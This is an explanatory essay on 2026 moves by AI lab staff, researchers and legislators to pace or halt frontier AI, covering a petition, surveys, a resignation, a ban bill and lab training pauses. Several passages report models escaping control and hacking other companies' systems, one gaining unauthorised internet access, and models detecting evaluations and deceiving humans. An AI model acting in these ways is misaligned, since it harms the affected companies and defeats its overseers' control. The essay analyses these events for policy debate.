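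The letter doesn't specify the tools, but many of them would probably be the ones a halt needs. MIRI's Malo Bourgon responded by offering some of the institute's research as a starting point. One result was that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the operator reports enough information. This would help the inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty rerun a data centre's declared work.

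### Who signed?

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, records 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The Next Web gave the same total in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 the next day, and the blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August.

The list opens with four chief scientists or their equivalents: John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. Besides Amodei, the executives who signed include Mark Chen, who runs research at OpenAI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Altman and Hassabis are not among the senior signatories at the top of the list. Many well-known alignment researchers signed, including Jan Leike of Anthropic and Rohin Shah of Google. Victoria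 Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, also of Google, had signed the pause letter in 2023.

Dean Ball is a more surprising name, since he had called the October 2025 statement on superintelligence silly and was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by July 2026. He wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI down would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had already argued in June that no single lab should decide how fast AI advances. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

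So most signers, unlike many people who sign workplace petitions, were not defying their employers. Company support probably raised the number of signatures, and it makes each one weaker evidence of strong personal conviction. Even so, almost a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names, perhaps because they signed before they knew how their employers would respond.

Andrew Trask estimated what share of each workforce had signed by that evening, and Mowshowitz quotes his figures. The table shows Trask's estimates beside the totals in the GitHub copy.

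| Company | Signatures in the GitHub copy | Trask's count | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The shares are very rough. LinkedIn's totals depend on people updating their own profiles, and they include every kind of employee, as does the letter, which several recruiters and salespeople signed. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which may have included a few mentions that were not signatures. The figure for Google is the least reliable. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that number must be closer to the size of Google DeepMind's staff, but some of the signers work outside DeepMind, including one at Google Cloud.

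Nobody has calculated the share of each lab's research staff who signed, which would be the useful figure for judging what researchers think. It is probably higher than the share of all staff who signed. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people and that far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed. He also noticed the conspicuous absence of Elon Musk's xAI.

### What do the signers want?

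Seventy of the first-day signers added a public comment, and their views differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". David Clyde, who works on the first and largest stage of training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, argued much as MIRI does that the industry is trying to build things smarter than people, that nobody knows how to keep them under control, and that going ahead anyway is "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

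Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, came closest to endorsing a halt. Carroll wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", and that it would be prudent to build the trust and infrastructure for either in advance. Carroll was asking for the option of a ban, much like the off switch MIRI wants as a fallback.

Others signed while doubting that anyone should use the tools. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing heavy-handed and possibly extreme, and thought the world might never need it. She signed because nobody could safely invent a system for pacing AI in the middle of a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because, if governments are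 going to try it, he would rather they had planned it first.

Vie McCoy of OpenAI was proud to have signed but also wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". McCoy hoped for a future with many superintelligences and promised to fight any pause that threatened to last forever. Grace Atwood of Anthropic said slowing down should mean directing more research towards safety, not doing less research. Her colleague Luke Bennett thought there was nothing to lose from slowing down together.

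Peter Wildeford, the forecaster who had found MIRI's book overconfident, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause". The comments mostly support him, since even Gao and Clyde ask for a slowdown rather than a pause. But he also said he didn't think anyone wanted to stop AI now. That claim is too strong, because only about 6% of the signers left a comment, and someone who privately wanted a halt could have signed the letter as a first step.

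### Is the letter too weak?

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter clause by clause, and Mowshowitz reprinted the criticism with replies. Soares disliked the opening, which says that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed. He wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge's chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow.

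He was happier with the next part, on automated research, which he called "solid". But he objected that the phrase "to realize AI's potential" treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz thought this was too harsh, though he would have preferred the letter to say "potential upside".

They disagreed more substantially about the reasons the letter gives for buying time. One is to "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that readers would take this to mean incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, while many signers meant the risk that machines might replace humanity. The letter also mentions security measures and oversight, which he thinks would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity about risks was deliberate and correct, and that the letter presents security and oversight as necessary without claiming they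 would be enough.

Soares proposed saying instead that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that "may need" already protects signers from committing themselves, so they could be bold about the rest. Mowshowitz strongly preferred this version on its merits but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter a lot of signatures. He also defended "pace", which Soares had called a weasel word, because it distinguishes the request from earlier calls for a pause or a shutdown.

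There is some evidence for Mowshowitz's view. The 2025 call for a prohibition had fifteen signatories among current staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter, got 1,054 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a day, about seventy times as many. Wording can't explain the whole difference, because the July letter also had support from two of the companies, came after a frightening incident, and followed nine months in which AI had improved a great deal. But the difference is so large that it is hard to believe the stronger demand would have attracted nearly as many signatures.

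The ambiguity also has a drawback, as Soares suggested. A senator can read the letter as a request for help with computer security, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers fear extinction or would support a halt. Soares was still glad that the letter existed. He called it progress and "decent by the standards of 2024", but said that any mature field of engineering would find such a response laughably negligent. He guessed that the companies' communications teams had fought hard over the wording. Altman's remark that OpenAI helped shape it suggests that Soares was at least partly right.

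Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether the letter would have any effect. One argued that employees have power over their own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive, but little over a government that dislikes giving international bodies a say in military technology. They compared the signers to the physicists who built nuclear weapons but had little influence when they opposed them. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters are very useful because officials know they don't understand AI well, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

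### What do surveys of AI researchers show?

The number of signatures on a letter is a minimum count of the people who support its exact words. It can't show how many others read the letter and refused to sign, or what stronger measures the signers would support. A survey can also count opponents, if enough people reply and the question is about the policy in dispute. The available surveys of AI researchers have problems with both their response rates and the relevance of their questions.

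The most direct evidence comes from AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that drew on a survey of the scientific society's community. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, about two thirds of them academics. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that a "smaller, yet notable" group wanted to halt research on AGI until there were methods for fully controlling it. Most respondents either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

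These are different reasons for saying no. Someone who would welcome a halt but thinks it unenforceable might support it if MIRI's inspectors could enforce it. Full control is also a demanding condition, and a ban on AGI research would cover far more than a limit on very large training runs, so a researcher could reject the ban but accept the limit.

The survey's sample also has problems, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. In the section on ethics and safety, about 61% named regulation as a key way to make AI safe. Judging by the percentages in that section, roughly 160 people, a third of all respondents, answered most of it. People who chose it probably worry about safety more than their colleagues do.

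Most respondents also doubted that AGI was close. According to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce it. People who believe that have little reason to support a halt. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers mostly work at the companies doing the scaling, says that automated AI research might be near. Some of the difference may come from where people work, and some from timing. AAAI's panel finished in spring 2025, and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so a new survey might well get different answers.

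O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3% of those contacted. The response rate they report is higher, at 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

Of those who replied, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with the concern behind calls for a halt. The most common answer, at 11%, was deliberate misuse by criminals and others. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

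The question doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Respondents named one worry, so their answers show only what worried them most. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about disinformation, because it is already happening, and might also support a halt.

Older work by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, suggests that many researchers held views like that. In October 2023 Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half put the probability at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, that asking the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues agree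 with him, and add that forecasts hide how uncertain researchers are.

Dietterich has a point, because people asked for a probability may feel that zero is the wrong answer. But the open question has the opposite bias, since it counts a risk only if that risk is the respondent's biggest worry. The true level of concern is probably between the two surveys' results, and neither result shows how many researchers want governments to stop AI development.

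A survey on a narrower subject did ask about a ban. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers what governments and developers should do about AI that has feelings or other conscious experiences. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* scored their answers so that negative numbers mean disagreement:

| Proposal | Average among AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | −0.91 |
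| Developers should never build it | −0.70 |
| Governments should discourage it | −0.53 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 |
| Developers should adopt safeguards now | +0.79 |

About 250 researchers rated each proposal. Conscious AI differs from frontier AI, and many people may consider it far-fetched or harmless, so the average rating for a ban is weak evidence of how much support MIRI's treaty has. The differences between the ratings are more informative. Researchers liked safeguards, were almost evenly divided on regulation, and disliked a ban most. If they feel the same way about frontier AI, that would help explain why a letter about tools did so much better than a call for a prohibition.

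### What do people who work on AI safety want?

People in AI safety worry more, but recent surveys of them are small. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, according to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026). Fifteen per cent put it at 70% or above.

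The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three kinds of work, from a list of fourteen, that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy ranked at the top, along with policy, corporate advocacy and relations between the United States and China. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth.

This is weaker evidence than it seems of a change like the one MIRI made in 2024. The question was about additional resources, and people in a field that already spends heavily on technical research might want to expand something else without thinking any less of the research. Advocacy could also mean campaigning for better testing as easily as for a halt. The organisers did not list a pause among the options. One respondent wanted to add a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium and give it "much more", conceding that it would be hard to achieve but arguing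 that every plan for going ahead at full speed looked fragile.

The survey's results also depend on who attended the summit. One critic thought that the attendees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and that some had read influential memos before answering. Another listed five groups with distinct views, including people close to MIRI and people close to PauseAI, and doubted that the summit had invited the strongest critics from each. An attendee replied that two or three of the five were decently represented. If the missing people were mostly from MIRI's and PauseAI's circles, the survey understates the field's support for a halt.

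*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, let readers vote for or against each of a list of policies, from subsidising superintelligence to never building AGI. Only about 30 people voted, and nobody checked whether they worked on AI safety. The strongest support was for pausing AI now if every country did so. Voters also supported pausing after a major disaster, or once AI had greatly accelerated its own development.

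Voters gave only moderate support to shutting AI down for decades, the option closest to what MIRI wants. They gave almost no support to a pause by one country and strongly opposed never building AGI. So the few who voted on the forum where Yudkowsky made his name were not united behind his policy. The person who ran the poll thought people were agreeing with anything they considered good, even if it was insufficient, so some supporters of the short pause may have wanted much more.

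### How does the wording change the answer?

In the LessWrong poll, an immediate pause was the most popular policy when it included the words "if it is done globally", and almost nobody supported it without them. The same people voted on both versions, which differed in whether a country that paused would give up its lead. The July letter avoids the problem of losing a lead by calling for an international effort. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed it while insisting that the United States should keep its advantage and not slow down if its competitors continue.

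Polls of the American public show another effect of wording, though they don't measure researchers' views. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems. Its *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 66% chose standards and 21% chose a ban. Three months later, another polling firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligence and stop advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

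One person could easily have given both answers, even though they look contradictory. In June, voters had to choose between a ban and standards, but in September they could have both, and rejecting the bill might have seemed like accepting the present lack of rules. Campaigners for a halt could quote the 68%, and opponents the 21%.

A question for researchers would have to specify the same details: whether China had also agreed, whether inspectors could detect cheating, what developers would have to stop doing, and whether strict regulation was available instead. AAAI's respondents could have said no because they doubted enforcement. Asking them to assume enforcement worked would separate those who think a halt is undesirable from those who think it is impossible.

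## What did Jacob Coxon's resignation change?

On 8 September 2026, six weeks after lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had studied mathematics at Cambridge and spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI. Many of the best-known researchers to leave labs with public warnings had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped make the models more capable. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

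Coxon left before he owned any Anthropic shares. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, based on an interview with him, reports that he had been there for four months and that staff must stay for six before their stock vests. (TechSpot dates his move to July, which would make his stay about two months.) He still held equity in OpenAI, according to the same interview. That stake would probably lose value if the labs slowed down, so it gives him no obvious motive to exaggerate. It might gain a little if Anthropic did badly, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly.

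### What did he say about the two companies?

In the first of seven posts, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He then gave a different explanation for each, quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first.

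In an interview for TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said he thought that more of OpenAI's staff than of Anthropic's were there just for the money or had not considered the danger. He said OpenAI also leaked a lot, which made people wary of speaking candidly and made it hard to tell what executives really believed, whereas people at Anthropic debated the risks openly.

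Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. So his charge of irresponsibility is mainly about Anthropic taking part in the race at all, rather than about any particular lapse.

Coxon told TIME that AI was obviously speeding up and was not under control; no single discovery made him leave. On speed, he pointed to mathematics, where OpenAI had recently announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem in 88 hours. He feared that if AI research sped up in the same way, each advance would hasten the next. On control, he cited the break-in at Hugging Face and said that models now detect when someone is testing them. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*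 reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027.

Outsiders already knew most of this, but Coxon could add testimony about what people at the labs say in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear to colleagues. Outsiders can't normally check such a claim, but in this case some of his colleagues spoke up.

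### Why does he think good intentions are not enough?

Coxon describes Anthropic as trapped in a race. Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs each think superintelligence has a 15% chance of killing everyone if they build it first and a 30% chance if their rival does. Both will race, even if they think slowing down together would cut the risk to 5%. More conscientious staff would not help much, since a lab that is surer of its own care has even more reason to want to win. An agreement or a law could change the labs' choice. Coxon now believes that no company can responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

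The labs' reasoning also depends on their being right about their rivals. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. In his posts, he wrote that anyone who tries to "speedrun alignment" should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. He thought a better path probably did exist, and called himself optimistic about coordination.

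### Did he call for a halt?

Coxon wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable, but that the world was not on track to prevent a global race. He added that preventing one "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". This is support for a pause if milder measures fail. He did not say how long the ban should last, who would enforce it or what would end it.

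Coxon's minimum demand, he told TIME, was only that the leading companies agree not to use their powerful internal models to accelerate recursive self-improvement. A lab could agree to that and still train larger models by other means.

An article in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon never told the public what to do. His last post asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down "or take this moment to call for different conditions". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) took this as a call to follow his lead, but a researcher could call for different conditions without resigning. Coxon hoped to go on to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which had proposed a managed slowdown that July.

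### Why did his colleagues agree with him and stay?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up that Common Dreams quotes, he said that the risk from present models was low, but that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

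Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036, while Coxon's warning covers a little over three. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's estimate was personal and not a company forecast. The number was also not unusual. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan was probably more informative, because his job puts him in a good position to know.

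Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a longer account in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible developers would otherwise win. He added that their methods can nudge an AI towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align it. He said the plan, as far as there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

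OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, so it can't have been a response to the resignation. Nolan reports that Pachocki considered a race towards recursive self-improvement risky. He favoured voluntary slowdowns by the labs and binding rules that might make every company move at a more considered pace. But he also argued that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe.

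That last belief, which resembles the plan Marks described, is a reason not to want a halt. If researchers are relying on better models to solve alignment, a halt might leave them with models that can't. Hubinger's view of present models is a reason to delay a halt, since it implies that the danger comes later, but that reason is weaker if recursive self-improvement is arriving sooner than expected.

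Whether to stay at a lab is a separate question from what to ask of governments. Marks works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. If he left, Anthropic would continue with one fewer safety researcher. Coxon could not make the same case for staying, because his work on pretraining made the models more powerful. The two could therefore agree on the risk and both be right about where to work. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

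But safety researchers can stay at a lab and still ask for a halt. Marks wrote that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", and he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call for the tools to do so. Two weeks later, a few lab employees went further and publicly supported a bill to ban superintelligence, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Since working at a lab did not rule out supporting a ban, their example suggests that those who stayed silent mostly disagreed with it or feared the consequences of supporting it.

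### How did sceptics and the companies respond?

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was struck less by Coxon than by the replies. He remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That forecast was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about timing. It is weaker evidence against Hubinger's estimate, which allows ten years. Newport's title also raises a moral objection. If a company's own experts believe its work might kill everyone, the public can reasonably object to that work whether or not the experts are right.

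The journalist Taylor Lorenz dismissed Coxon's thread as "sanctimonious doomer posting". Coxon replied in TIME that the chief executives had said much the same in public. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 extinction statement. Another article in Fortune (2026) observed that people more senior than Coxon had given versions of his warning at least four times since 2023, and that his differed in its reach and political setting.

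Some sceptics suspected a coordinated campaign, because the Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within a quarter of an hour. paddo thought this showed only that Coxon had given the newspaper the story in advance, as people leaving with a message often do. Coordination would not explain why Hubinger and Marks replied in agreement with him. The thread passed 90 million views within a day, which paddo credited to those replies. That is plausible but hard to test, because the thread also followed a summer of alarming incidents.

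Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. paddo reports that Anthropic later told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he mostly agreed with Coxon. But a day earlier, in his essay calling for slower progress, he had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Unlike Amodei, Coxon was willing to consider a ban on improving models. By 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei was calling even a pause infeasible and undesirable.

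### What happened in Washington?

The order of events limits how much Coxon can have caused:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 August | Senator Bernie Sanders asks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training |
| 3 September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
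| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |

Coxon got senators' attention. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the thread "scary as hell", paddo reports. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that a specialist argument about probabilities had suddenly become a gut-level question for lawmakers and investors, and that Hubinger's reply had made the warning far more explosive.

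Sanders did not need Coxon's resignation to persuade him. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported on his August letter, in which he warned the chief executives that senators would act if they did not. When he and Casar announced their bill, they said they were acting because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their models had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also cites the companies' earlier promises to stop if their technology outran their safeguards. Coxon's thread may have won the bill more coverage, but neither the idea nor the timing came from him.

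The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The US government would also have to seek agreements to ban superintelligence abroad, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some in the tech industry objected to this, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

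The ban might cover much more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement. Some people would say the best models of 2026 already meet the bill's definition. The bill would also prohibit systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, which existing models have shown. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the new department interpreted these definitions.

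Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Even some allies did not fully support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

Congress had not passed the bill by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, discussed three other proposals that would set up a regulator able to block dangerous models. None of them had become law either. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both houses, which should improve the bill's chances of a hearing, but President Trump could still veto it.

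### Did Coxon cause OpenAI to pause?

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, three weeks before Coxon resigned. It said it would stop some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking ability. She thought the steps were partly a response to growing concern within the industry. OpenAI still began training a new model on 28 August, which it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable model it had released. It told reporters this on the day Coxon resigned.

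The second pause began twelve days after his resignation and went further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Public alarm may have made the company more willing to stop, but it attributed the pause to the incident. It resumed frontier training without live internet access and with a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

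## Why did these people change their position?

Some people came to support a halt because they now thought AI was more dangerous, and others because they now thought governments might be able to stop it. Others had believed both for years and only later became willing to say so publicly. These changes are evidence of different things. A researcher who became more worried after using a new model provides evidence about the model, while an organisation that became more hopeful about governments provides evidence about politics. A person who spoke up after leaving a job that kept them quiet mainly gives outsiders a reason to wonder who else is keeping quiet.

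Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have both described how their views changed, and both had spent their careers making AI more capable.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton long believed that AI with greater general intelligence than a person was 30 to 50 years away, but by May 2023 he thought it might be only five. He told the American broadcaster NPR that a Google chatbot had unsettled him by seeming to understand a joke (Allyn, 2023, *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*).

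He also had a more technical reason, which he explained at a conference on 3 May. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had always assumed computer models were less powerful than the brain. But models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a brain and, by his estimate, contain about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Many copies of one model can also run at once and share whatever any of them learns, while a person who has learned quantum mechanics can pass it on only through long and painful teaching.

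Two days before the conference, the New York Times had reported that he was leaving Google. He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business, and told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, that he couldn't do that "as long as I'm paid by Google". He also cited his age, 75, and said that Google had acted very responsibly, so he doesn't seem to have left over a grievance. In *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview (Lazarus, 2023), he said that he had been unable to sleep for months, so he had probably been worried for some time before he said so in public.

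In the spring of 2023 Hinton had a new belief about the danger and was newly free to talk about it, but he still opposed a pause. He called the idea "utterly unrealistic" and told CNN that China would not stop if the United States did, according to Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. On 5 May he tweeted that people should continue to develop AI because of its possible benefits, but put comparable resources into making it safe. At the conference he conceded that stopping might be rational, but he thought it naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing.

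Hinton kept saying this for years. The title of WNYC Studios' radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying it is "far too late" to stop AI. In April 2025, according to Fortune, he said that AI was moving faster than he had expected and that AGI might arrive within ten years. That July, on One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he discussed why nobody could simply switch AI off any more. Three months later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

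Hinton apparently had not become more hopeful about stopping AI. In October 2026, a year after signing, he said on another podcast that AI development would not stop and that AI was too beneficial to refuse altogether. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he wanted governments to treat frontier AI like a new medicine, requiring companies to prove a system safe to independent evaluators before releasing it. He thought people might have only a year or two left to prepare. He had just briefed some US senators in private and was slightly more optimistic afterwards, though he pointed out that senators who attend such meetings already care more than most.

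These positions are compatible if Hinton distinguishes AI in general from superintelligence, and he seems to. In September 2026 he told Australian radio that nobody knows whether people can control systems smarter than themselves, and that building them before someone finds out would be foolish (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). That is close to what he signed in 2025. He could also think that governments should prohibit superintelligence without expecting them to do it. His public demand changed between 2023 and 2025, and his remarks from 2025 suggest that faster progress influenced this change more than any new confidence in governments.

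Hinton has given odds of 10% to 20% that AI will destroy humanity within a few decades, but on the radio he would say only that an honest figure was well above 1% and well below 99%. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure had no basis in science and that all of his predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. By November he was saying that people might have been "better off never developing" AI, though his demands did not go that far. TechRadar took the headline *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* from this remark.

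### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio published his own account, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, on 12 August 2023. He wrote it partly to correct a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said. He describes a change that took about four years from the first argument to the first action.

He had worked on AI since 1986, mostly as pure science. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on how people might lose control of superhuman AI, and understood the argument but carried on as before. He thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, so society would get plenty of benefits first. He also doubted that anyone could design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind. He was glad somebody was studying the problem. He now thinks he was "somehow looking the other way".

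When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent almost a decade trying to give neural networks. He suspected that OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental and had mostly added computing power and data. He had also been working for two years on a new training method that might close the remaining gap. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

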